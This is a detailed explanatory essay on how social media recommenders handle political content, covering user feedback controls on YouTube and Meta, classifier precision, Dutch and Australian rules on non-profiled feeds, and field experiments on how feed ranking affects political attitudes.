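Recommenders get very little explicit feedback. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Chen and colleagues based on data from Tencent News, a Chinese service that recommends videos, puts explicit signals such as dislikes and comments at about 0.3% of all interactions. At that rate, someone who watches 100 short videos a day sends about two such signals a week, and not all comments are complaints. The researchers collected 320,000 interactions but had only about 1,000 cases in which a user explained why they disliked a video.

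Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American YouTube users and adjusted the answers to match the age and sex of YouTube's adult audience. About 94% knew of the dislike button, but 44% did not know of "Not interested" and 65% did not know of "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew of "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for "Don't recommend channel" and 2.5 for dislike.

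Design also affects how much feedback people send. YouTube's own feedback options take at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. Among volunteers other than the heaviest users, those with Mozilla's button sent 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, and those without it sent 23. Both rates are far higher than Tencent's figure would suggest, but the two studies counted different things, and people who install an extension to study bad recommendations probably complain more than most.

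Because explicit signals are so rare, companies also infer dislike from behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a version of their model on skipped items, and users' overall enjoyment, as Google measured it, rose by 0.4%. But a skip is even more ambiguous than a press of the button. The woodworker may scroll past an election post because they don't want to see it, because they have already seen it or because they need to get back to work.

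### What one press leaves unsaid

Even a deliberate press could mean several things, and each calls for a different change to the feed.

| What the woodworker objects to | What they would still welcome |
|---|---|
| The topic | Anything except politics |
| The leaning | The same story from the other side |
| The source | Election news from another channel |
| The tone | A calm report on the same candidate |
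| The timing | The same post tomorrow, but not during an evening of joinery |

Of these five, only the source has its own button, "Don't recommend channel". After pressing "Not interested" on the homepage, viewers can say why, but YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* lists only two reasons for a computer or phone: they have already watched the video, or they don't like it. The page also mentions a control labelled "Not" followed by the name of a topic. Viewers use it to report a video that doesn't belong under the topic they have chosen to browse, not to reject the topic itself.

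A feed can get worse if the system misjudges why a viewer disliked a video. Chen and colleagues give the example of a woman who likes videos about food and animals but hates one of people barbecuing rabbits. A system that compares topics would rate that video an excellent match. If it responded to her dislike by suppressing all food videos, it would remove something she enjoys. The researchers trained language models to infer the likely reasons for a dislike from a user's history and the content of the video. In a live test on the platform, the rate at which people quickly skipped videos fell by 9.4%. The researchers' categories of dislike cover upsetting or vulgar content, conflicting values, dullness and disturbing images. A viewer who is tired of politics doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

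### Changes in 2025 and 2026

YouTube has changed several of these controls since the two audits. Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* reports that in late 2025 YouTube tested merging "Dislike" and "Not interested" on its short videos. YouTube said many people used them interchangeably or weren't sure how they differed.

In June 2026, YouTube announced that it was retiring the dislike button on Shorts and would rely on "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel" instead. It said a dislike could mean anything from "poor audio quality" to "not my cup of tea". PPC Land adds that "Not interested" on Shorts now asks viewers for specific reasons. This could help the woodworker if viewers can say whether they dislike politics or just that one video, and if the recommender treats those answers differently.

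Longer videos keep their dislike button. Rumours spread in October 2026 that YouTube was hiding it, but Schoon (2026) reports in *YouTube says it's not hiding the dislike button* that the company denied this. The change applied only to creators looking at their own videos, as Stinson (2026) also explains in *Can't Find YouTube's Dislike Button?*.

YouTube's "Not interested" button doesn't let viewers reject a topic. A guide to viewer controls that YouTube published in March 2026 describes no way to exclude a subject or keyword from recommendations, according to PPC Land, and doesn't say how many times a viewer must press the button to make a difference. The surest option is to delete watch history and turn it off, but the homepage then recommends no videos at all. A viewer who likes joinery would lose those recommendations along with the election posts.

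The most promising addition is custom feeds, which YouTube builds from a viewer's typed request. YouTube began testing them in November 2025 and has since offered them to more people in the United States. Social Media Today reports that users can now keep up to eight. heise online's *YouTube* points out that custom feeds reverse the older approach of teaching the system what one does not want. The woodworker could ask for hand-tool joinery without rejecting anything. They could also try adding "no politics", although both audits are too old to show whether YouTube would follow this.

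A custom feed exists alongside the main one. According to YouTube's help page, videos watched in a custom feed go into the viewer's ordinary watch history and may influence the main homepage. Watching only joinery videos in a custom feed could therefore still raise the woodworker's second number, and with it the chance of an election post on the main homepage.

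## Meta's political-content setting and the feed without profiling

Meta lets people on Facebook, Instagram and Threads ask for less politics of every kind, rather than reject one video or channel at a time as on YouTube. A classifier labels posts as political, and the feed shows more or fewer of them depending on the setting. The woodworker wouldn't have to reject anything, and it wouldn't matter whether an election post had arrived through correlated tastes, shared wording, popularity or angry replies.

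Suppose that choosing "less" multiplied the score of every political post by 0.3. The election post in the woodworker's feed would drop from 0.53 to 0.16, below the jazz clip's 0.24. The woodworking video would stay at 0.92, whereas a strong response to "not interested" lowered it to 0.70. Watching more joinery wouldn't easily undo the setting, because the woodworker's second number would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.8 before the election post scored as high as the jazz clip.

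The real adjustment is probably more complex than one multiplication. It also depends on what the classifier labels political. If a woodworking video complained about timber tariffs and the classifier labelled it political, its score would fall from 0.92 to 0.28.

### From demotion to a choice of three levels

Meta first reduced political content without giving users a choice. In *Political Content in Feeds*, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in February that Facebook would temporarily show less of it to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and soon afterwards in the United States. The two product directors said people didn't want politics to take over their feeds. They exempted posts from government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities.

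That August, Meta began to change how it ranked political posts. It gave less weight to how likely a user was to comment on or share a post, and more to how likely they were to react negatively. Meta applied the lower weights for comments and shares worldwide in July 2022.

This change targets posts that rank well because people argue with them. In the earlier example using X's weights, expected replies lifted the election post's score to 0.037, above the joinery video's 0.013. If X had cut the reply weight from 5 to 1 for political posts only, the election post would have scored −0.023.

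In February 2024, Meta went further. MediaPost's *Meta Will Stop Recommending Political Content On Instagram, Threads* reports that both apps would by default stop recommending political posts from accounts a user didn't follow. Posts from followed accounts were unaffected, and people who wanted political recommendations had to turn the limit off. For someone who follows only woodworkers, the default should have blocked most election posts, apart from any the classifier missed.

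Meta began giving Facebook its own political-content setting in September 2024. It said then that users who changed the default might see more political content.

Meta reversed its approach to political content in January 2025. Adam Mosseri, who leads Instagram and Threads, said that many people wanted political recommendations and that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around political content (The Washington Times, 2025). Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all* reports that users would be able to choose between less, standard and more, with standard as the default. Engadget also called the decision one of several that looked like attempts to win favour with Donald Trump, who was about to return to office.

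Under the policy Meta last updated in September 2025, its apps treat politics more like any other subject. They may recommend political posts from strangers in Facebook's feed, Instagram's Reels and Explore sections, and Threads notifications. On Facebook, people now have to turn off the default option to see less politics, whereas less than a year earlier they had to change the default to see more.

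Mosseri's point about the red line also applies to the new setting. Meta can stop separating political posts from others for people who leave the setting on standard, but it still has to decide which posts are political to show someone less politics.

### A recipe, a protest and a clinic

Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* defines political posts as those "potentially related to things like laws, elections or social topics". The word "potentially" makes this definition very broad, and almost anything people disagree about could be a social topic.

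A recipe video in which the cook mentions that eggs have become expensive could count as political under the definition, because the cost of living is a social topic. Few viewers would see it that way, but most would if a candidate said the same sentence in a cooking video a week before an election. A classifier that used only the transcript couldn't tell the two videos apart.

Stepanov and Gupta wrote in 2023 that Meta was looking at comments to help determine whether a post was political. Meta might therefore classify a recipe as political after it was posted if commenters blamed the government for the price of eggs.

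When an athlete kneels in protest before a match, the protest is about a social topic, but the clip may contain no political words. The classifier would then have to recognise the gesture or rely on the caption and comments. It is also unclear whether a fan who chose "less" would want to see the clip, because some would be glad to miss it and others would be annoyed not to know what had happened.

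A mistake could do more harm with a health post about abortion. A clinic's list of side effects is medical information, but a post explaining how late in pregnancy an abortion is legal is clearly about the law. Someone who chose "less" to avoid campaign arguments might still need both posts. Meta exempted some official health information from its 2021 tests, but its current policy page doesn't mention an exemption.

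In all three cases, the definition is based on a post's subject, but people may object to the post's tone or partisanship. A better classifier would apply the definition more accurately but would not address those objections.

### Two kinds of classifier error

A classifier can wrongly label an ordinary post as political (a false positive), or it can miss a political one (a false negative). If p is the share of posts that are political, r the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of other posts that it wrongly labels, then the proportion of labelled posts that really are political is:

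precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 posts if a classifier caught 90% of political posts and mislabelled 2% of the others. These rates are invented.

| Political share of posts | Correctly labelled political | Wrongly labelled political | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| 3% | 27 | 19 | 3 |
| 50% | 450 | 10 | 50 |

When half the posts are political, almost every post labelled political is labelled correctly, but when only 1% are, about two-thirds of those labels are wrong, even though the classifier is equally good in both cases. A topic control could therefore be least precise for someone like the woodworker, who sees little politics.

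Users are more likely to notice political posts that the setting misses than ordinary posts that it demotes by mistake. The woodworker will see any election post that gets through and may conclude that the setting doesn't work. They won't see the chair-making video that was pushed down the feed, so they can't complain about it. A company that relied on complaints would tend to make its classifier stricter, which would hide still more ordinary posts.

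People who publish posts are more likely to notice the false positives. The National (2025) reports that media companies criticised Meta's reductions, which affected traffic to news websites, and that many articles were said to have been caught by accident. News organisations have an interest in making that argument, but Stepanov and Gupta themselves warned in 2021 that the changes would affect public affairs content more broadly and might reduce publishers' traffic.

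### How much politics the changes removed

Meta reported in 2022 that giving comments and shares less weight was an effective way to reduce political content. People who experienced the change also told Meta they saw less content they didn't find valuable. Stepanov and Gupta do not give the size of either effect.

Meta's other figures don't show what effect the changes had. Meta said political content made up about 3% of what Americans saw on Facebook when the tests began, a figure it revised in November 2022, and less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds in April 2023. The two figures are too vague to compare, and they may cover different groups of people.

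An average of 3% can also hide large differences. If one user in ten had a feed that was 21% political and everyone else's was 1% political, the average would still be 3%. In that case, the setting could benefit a few people a great deal but most people very little. About half the posts shown to the new X accounts that the Wall Street Journal tested in 2024 were political, although the Journal and Meta may not have counted the same posts as political.

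Researchers could measure the setting's effect directly with several pairs of test accounts that differed only in whether they were set to "less" or "more". Checking the posts by hand could also show how often "less" removed recipes and how often it let campaign clips through.

### Turning politics down on each app

KQED's *How to opt out of Meta’s political content limit* explains how to find the 2024 version of the setting on Instagram. Users open their profile, tap the three horizontal lines, go to "Content preferences" and choose "Political content". That version had a limit that users could turn off. Since the 2025 reversal, users have chosen between less, standard and more political content. Threads has the same three levels. On Facebook, the setting is also under "Content Preferences". Users can change the setting at any time on all three apps.

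TikTok introduced sliders for broad subjects, including current affairs, in 2025. That category covers more than politics, so someone who turned it down might also see less about floods or train strikes.

X's muted words rely on a list that the user writes, so no classifier can mislabel a recipe as political. They may work better for someone who wants no posts about one candidate. Someone tired of politics in general could never list every relevant word and probably needs a topic control.

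There is some independent evidence from a research system that topic controls can work. The American voters who could adjust sliders in the news recommender described earlier used them to get noticeably milder articles. But the researchers built that system to follow the sliders, and a company may give its setting much less influence. Stepanov and Gupta describe tests of ranking changes but none of the setting itself.

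### The right to a feed without profiling

Europeans can also turn off personal predictions altogether. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a version of their recommender that doesn't use profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests or other traits. Article 27(3) requires platforms to make it easy to choose between versions, and Article 25 bans manipulative designs known as dark patterns.

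Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling in 2025. According to the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025), the apps hid these feeds behind a logo, returned to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened the app, and removed direct access to features such as messages for anyone who chose the feed without profiling.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group on 2 October 2025. It ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice when the user moved to another part of the app or closed and reopened it. Meta also had to make the choice easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's Android home page and in Reels on both apps. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the judges' view that making people choose again and again "leads to choice fatigue".

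The court had used a fast procedure because the Netherlands was about to hold an election. Meta argued that any order should apply only until the vote, and that it needed six to twelve months to make the changes. The election was less than four weeks away, so if the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta made the changes. The appeal court suspended enforcement on 28 October, the day before the election, and the changes were not in place when the Dutch voted. Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

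On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 per day, Meta would reach the limit after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million.

The judgment is a weaker precedent than this outcome suggests, because the appeal judges did not decide whether the lower court had interpreted the Digital Services Act correctly. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* reports that Meta withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the hearing, so the judges dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. Meta has said it will contest the lower court's interpretation in full proceedings. It has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but won't reassess the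 facts.

The ruling doesn't settle whether a platform may make the feed without profiling less convenient to use, because Bits of Freedom hadn't attached a specific claim to its complaint about missing features. Even if a platform keeps a user's choice of that feed, the user may well switch back to the profiled one after losing quick access to messages.

Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta had obeyed the order. *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), by its policy adviser Rejo Zenger, describes how hard this was. Meta introduced the changes in stages, so at least 4% of users still had the old interface two months later, and it often showed different groups different designs. When testers saw an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. By August, Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta appeared to comply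 with every part of the order. Because Bits of Freedom was Meta's opponent, this is fairly strong evidence that the choice persists, though the group did not measure how much politics the feed contained.

The order covers only Dutch users. Fabbri notes that the European Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, has not officially interpreted Article 27(3). In August 2025 the Commission was still seeking outside research on how often people use such options.

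### What goes when the profile goes

Dutch users can now keep an alternative feed that is chronological. Because it doesn't use what similar people engaged with, it completely breaks the link between the woodworker's hobby and a stranger's election post. It also removes joinery videos by people the woodworker had never heard of, which were recommended through the same calculation.

People can still see political posts from the accounts they follow. Suppose the woodworker follows nine furniture makers who each post once a day and a local newspaper that posts 27 times a day, with a third of its posts about politics. The chronological feed then contains 36 posts a day, nine of them (25%) political. If the woodworker skips most of the newspaper's posts, a ranked feed might show only one or two of the political ones. Chronological order gives more space to accounts that post often, and news outlets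 post far more often than most furniture makers.

When researchers switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of political content in their feeds rose. The woodworker could unfollow the newspaper, but would then miss its reports on the local craft fair.

A feed without profiling also doesn't have to be chronological. The Amsterdam order covers a "chronological or otherwise non-profiling-based" system, so in principle a platform could show everyone the same popular posts. During an election campaign, many of those would be political, and the woodworker would see them too. Someone who wants joinery posts from strangers but no election posts needs a feed that uses profiling to recommend the first but not the second. Turning profiling off can't provide such a feed, but a topic control is meant to.

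### Australia's choice of default

In September 2026 the Australian government announced a plan called My Feed, My Way, which would offer users a similar choice. Platforms would ask new and existing users whether they wanted their default feed to show personalised recommendations or the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the wider online safety law on 25 November.

The plan is milder than the switch to chronological defaults that Hutchinson (2026) describes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that communications minister Anika Wells said people would not have to opt in to the algorithm. GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) adds that the government's description leaves open how platforms order posts from followed accounts. A platform might therefore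 rank them by predicted engagement and still offer what the plan describes. The law gives the minister power to require platforms to offer the choice, but the detailed rules were still under consultation in late November.

Whether recommendations are on or off by default could matter more than whether users can turn them off. According to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026), most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless users asked for them. Such a default might be popular in the United States, where YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of people prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. But the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Hutchinson reports that, according to platforms, engagement always declines with chronological feeds,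 regardless of what people say they prefer. Lower engagement doesn't prove that people like those feeds less, because someone who has seen every new post from their friends may put the phone down.

Choosing a different feed doesn't stop a platform from building a profile. In Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, an expert says the company still collects data when the recommended feed is turned off. By the time a user switches back, the system may have learned more about them.

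### When a prediction reveals a political opinion

European data-protection law may restrict the profile itself. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This clearly covers a political party's membership list, but it is much harder to determine whether it covers a user's position in a recommender's embedding.

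Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who found a left-right direction in their reconstruction of X's recommender, argue that such findings blur the line between active and passive profiling. Profiling is active when a company sorts its users into left and right, and passive when a recommender picks up the same difference while learning whom people like to follow, perhaps without anyone at the company knowing. Their results suggest that passive profiling can order people by politics almost as well as a deliberate attempt would.

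One argument against applying Article 9 is that none of the 256 numbers in an embedding is labelled as political. Nobody could tell how a person votes by looking at them, and the researchers found the political direction only by comparing the numbers with separate estimates of people's leanings. A practical objection is that book purchases, page likes and card payments also predict politics, so if Article 9 applied to every record with some predictive power, it might cover much of what an ordinary shop keeps about its customers.

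The separate estimates are only a limited defence for X, because they came from lists of which politicians people follow, and X holds those lists. The reconstructed recommender also used this information when choosing which accounts to suggest. For users, it may make little difference whether the company ever labelled that direction.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly. In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing data about sexual orientation, since readers could infer the orientation from the name. This makes it hard to argue that inferences never count. But anyone can make that inference from the name alone, whereas inferring someone's political leaning from an embedding takes other data and a statistical model. Whether the article covers embeddings therefore depends largely on whether data "reveal" an opinion when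 someone could infer it, or only once someone has inferred it.

The left-right direction may also be almost useless for estimating the politics of a woodworker who follows no politicians. If Article 9 applied only to people whose politics the embedding captured reliably, X would have to estimate everyone's politics to find out whom it protected. Removing the direction has the same problem, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti needed estimates of people's leanings to find it. A company that wanted to keep political opinions out of its recommendations might first have to process them deliberately.

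## Experiments that switched people's feeds

Seeing more politics in a feed doesn't necessarily change people's opinions, so researchers have tested for this effect by randomly assigning people to different feeds and surveying them afterwards. Large tests on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes. A later test on X found an effect among people who started using the ranked feed, but not among those who stopped.

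### Turning X's ranked feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, ran their experiment on X without the company's help in the summer of 2023. The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% used the ranked For You feed, X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and return for a second survey, on average seven weeks later. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

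The 4,965 people who completed both surveys took part in one of two parallel experiments. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed on the chronological one. Among those who began on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed on the ranked one. The table shows how much switching changed each outcome compared with staying, in standard deviations.

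| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

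All the effects of switching the ranked feed on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are significant. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

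A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed, and a language model labelled them.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

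The ranked feed contained slightly more politics and much less content from news organisations. Ranking gave Democrats a somewhat wider mix of political posts, raising the conservative share from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3%. Among Republicans and independents, that share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%, yet these groups seem to account for nearly all of the change in opinion. The ranked feed therefore seems to have strengthened existing views more than it converted people, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

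### Follows that outlast the feed

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect is one-sided because the ranked feed introduces people to accounts that they then follow. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the ranked feed off did not lead people to unfollow anyone in particular, so the activists they already followed stayed in their chronological feeds.

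Suppose a woodworker spends a few weeks on a ranked feed and follows two activists it recommends. After switching back to a chronological feed, the woodworker still sees their posts. Exposure that began with personalisation (a filter bubble) now continues through the woodworker's own choice of whom to follow (selective exposure), so using the right to a feed without profiling would not remove the posts.

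The extension data fit this account. After seven weeks, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking with those of people who had not. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in the feeds of people who had switched, a difference that did not exist before the experiment. But only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them had not started on the chronological feed. The evidence on follows is also thin. The researchers had follow lists for 556 people who began on the chronological feed. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed, a gap of about ten people.

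Opinions could also persist regardless of which accounts people follow, because someone persuaded in the spring may still be persuaded in the autumn. The survey answers suggest that newcomers to the ranked feed reached the level of its long-term users within seven weeks. Anti-Zelensky sentiment was 40.9% among the newcomers and 41.0% among people who had used the ranked feed throughout, compared with 33.4% among those who stayed on the chronological feed. Both the influence of followed accounts and lasting persuasion would produce that pattern.

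Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default. They were slightly older and more educated, and they used X more for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but it cannot adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

Chance is a less likely explanation. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the overall index of attitudes would have fallen by 0.12. Instead it rose by 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.05. The gap between the two figures is nearly three times its standard error.

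Nature Asia's press release, *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), goes further and reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The researchers inferred this by comparing two groups who had started on different feeds. They did not switch the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 American election, Meta and a team of academics ran a series of experiments on consenting users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. Those users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both.

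The change had mixed effects on the quality of Facebook feeds. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the share of untrustworthy content rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences took their place. By that measure, Facebook's ranking had been showing people more partisan content from both sides.

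The switch did not detectably change how polarised people were on the issues, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about politics. Other experiments from the same project changed particular parts of the feed.

| Change | What happened to the feed | Detected effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| No reshared posts on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | None on polarisation |
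| Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | Such posts fell by about a third | None on eight measures |
| No political advertisements for six weeks | Advertisements disappeared | None |
| Untrustworthy sources removed for three months | Their posts fell by about 70% | None on ten measures per platform |

The advertising test in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Most presidential advertisements targeted the party's own supporters, who were already largely persuaded.

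The most recently published experiment removed content from untrustworthy sources. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) found that most people saw little of this content and a minority saw a lot. It made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of it, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Removing it took away only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook participant saw each day. Even the heaviest consumers showed no change in attitudes, though the estimates for them are less precise.

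Several features of Meta's chronological-feed experiment may have hidden an effect. Iyer notes that participants moved some of their time to YouTube and TikTok, which also have ranked feeds. Their friends kept the ranked feed, so it still influenced what those friends saw and shared. Participants had used ranked feeds for years and kept the friends, pages and groups they had found there. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about follows, switching people from a ranked feed to a chronological one, as Meta did, has less effect than switching them the other way.

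### Sixty-three emergency measures

Meta changed the comparison feed during the experiment. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some intended to make false claims about voter fraud less visible. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% while the measures may have been in force.

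Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's level is set at 100, the ranked feed's was about 59. Undoing a 24% cut would raise that to 59 / 0.76, or about 78. The ordinary ranked feed would then have contained about 22% less than the chronological one, roughly half the reported gap.

This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the drop in views began on 3 November, almost six weeks into a three-month experiment. A surge of false election claims could also have masked some of the measures' effect. Still, the correction is a good reason not to assume that Facebook's everyday ranking protected people from untrustworthy news as well as the experiment suggests.

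The measures matter less for the finding on attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues showed that the comparison was with an unusually clean feed, so a harmful effect of the ordinary feed could have gone unnoticed. They did not show that anyone's opinions would have changed under the usual ranking.

The dispute is partly about who controls the evidence. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that academics who depend on a platform's own data and classifiers produce findings that others can't replicate or properly review. Iyer reports that the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) argues for working without the companies on practical grounds, since they rarely agree to collaborate.

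### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers can avoid needing a platform's permission by building a replica. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. Across four experiments, 8,883 Americans watched videos about either gun control or the minimum wage.

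In the first three experiments, each person began with one video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos that agreed with the one just watched and two that disagreed, while a slanted system offered three that agreed and one that disagreed. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

The slanted system raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12. People also chose 4 to 5 percentage points more videos from their own side than they would have by clicking at random. Both the recommender and the viewers' own choices therefore narrowed what people saw, and in this setting the recommender narrowed it at least as much.

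People's policy opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, nearly all the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives' views 0.03 more conservative. Moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05, as much as if one in five of them had moved one step on every five-point question.

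The experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Moderates who began with a conservative video did end up with noticeably different views from those who began with a liberal one. Videos on the site could therefore change people's views, but making the recommendations more slanted added little.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose every video, and some participants watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme. This tested for a "rabbit hole" rather than a filter bubble. The sequence did not produce substantial polarisation either. Liu and colleagues stress that these results don't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

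### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Some researchers have changed one kind of political post rather than the whole feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a ten-day experiment on X that 1,256 Americans completed in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that passed their For You feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

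For the first three days, the extension changed nothing, and hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw. For the next week, it moved nearly all hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'. Participants then rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their comparison group, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Americans' feelings toward the other party have cooled by about that much roughly every three years. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants did not notice any change in their feeds.

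The two effects are suspiciously similar in size, given that the extension demoted an average of 85 posts per person per day but added only 11. Perhaps adding a few hostile posts has as much effect as demoting many. The more cautious reading is that both estimates are imprecise. The plausible range is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second.

A much longer experiment found a similar but smaller benefit. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Two moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of those also moved down insults and outrage. Another two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties or were likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth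 added news from credible outlets.

Together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Only the ranking that demoted insults and outrage and the ranking that added news had significant effects individually. People can therefore become slightly less hostile while seeing more public affairs content, which suggests that the tone of political content matters more for polarisation than its quantity.

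With the new rankings, participants spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments are more consistent than their headlines suggest. On both X and Meta's platforms, switching between ranked and chronological feeds had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. On X, switching did affect people's views on policy and the news. Those views are probably easier to shift in a few weeks than party loyalty, and the Meta project concentrated on broader attitudes during a hard-fought election.

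Switching off the algorithm also had opposite effects on how much politics people saw. It gave them more on Facebook in 2020, but less on X in 2023, where they also saw far more posts from news organisations. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the Instagram experiment took place before the app's feed became heavily algorithmic in the summer of 2021. The experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with one that was much closer to chronological than today's.

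The experiments lasted from 23 minutes to six months, but duration alone does not explain much of the difference in their results. The longest did not find the largest effects. However, the experiments differed in what they changed, and a feed may influence people most in the first weeks, when they are discovering whom to follow.

The size of an experiment limits which effects it can find. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times as large as the standard error of its estimate:

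smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

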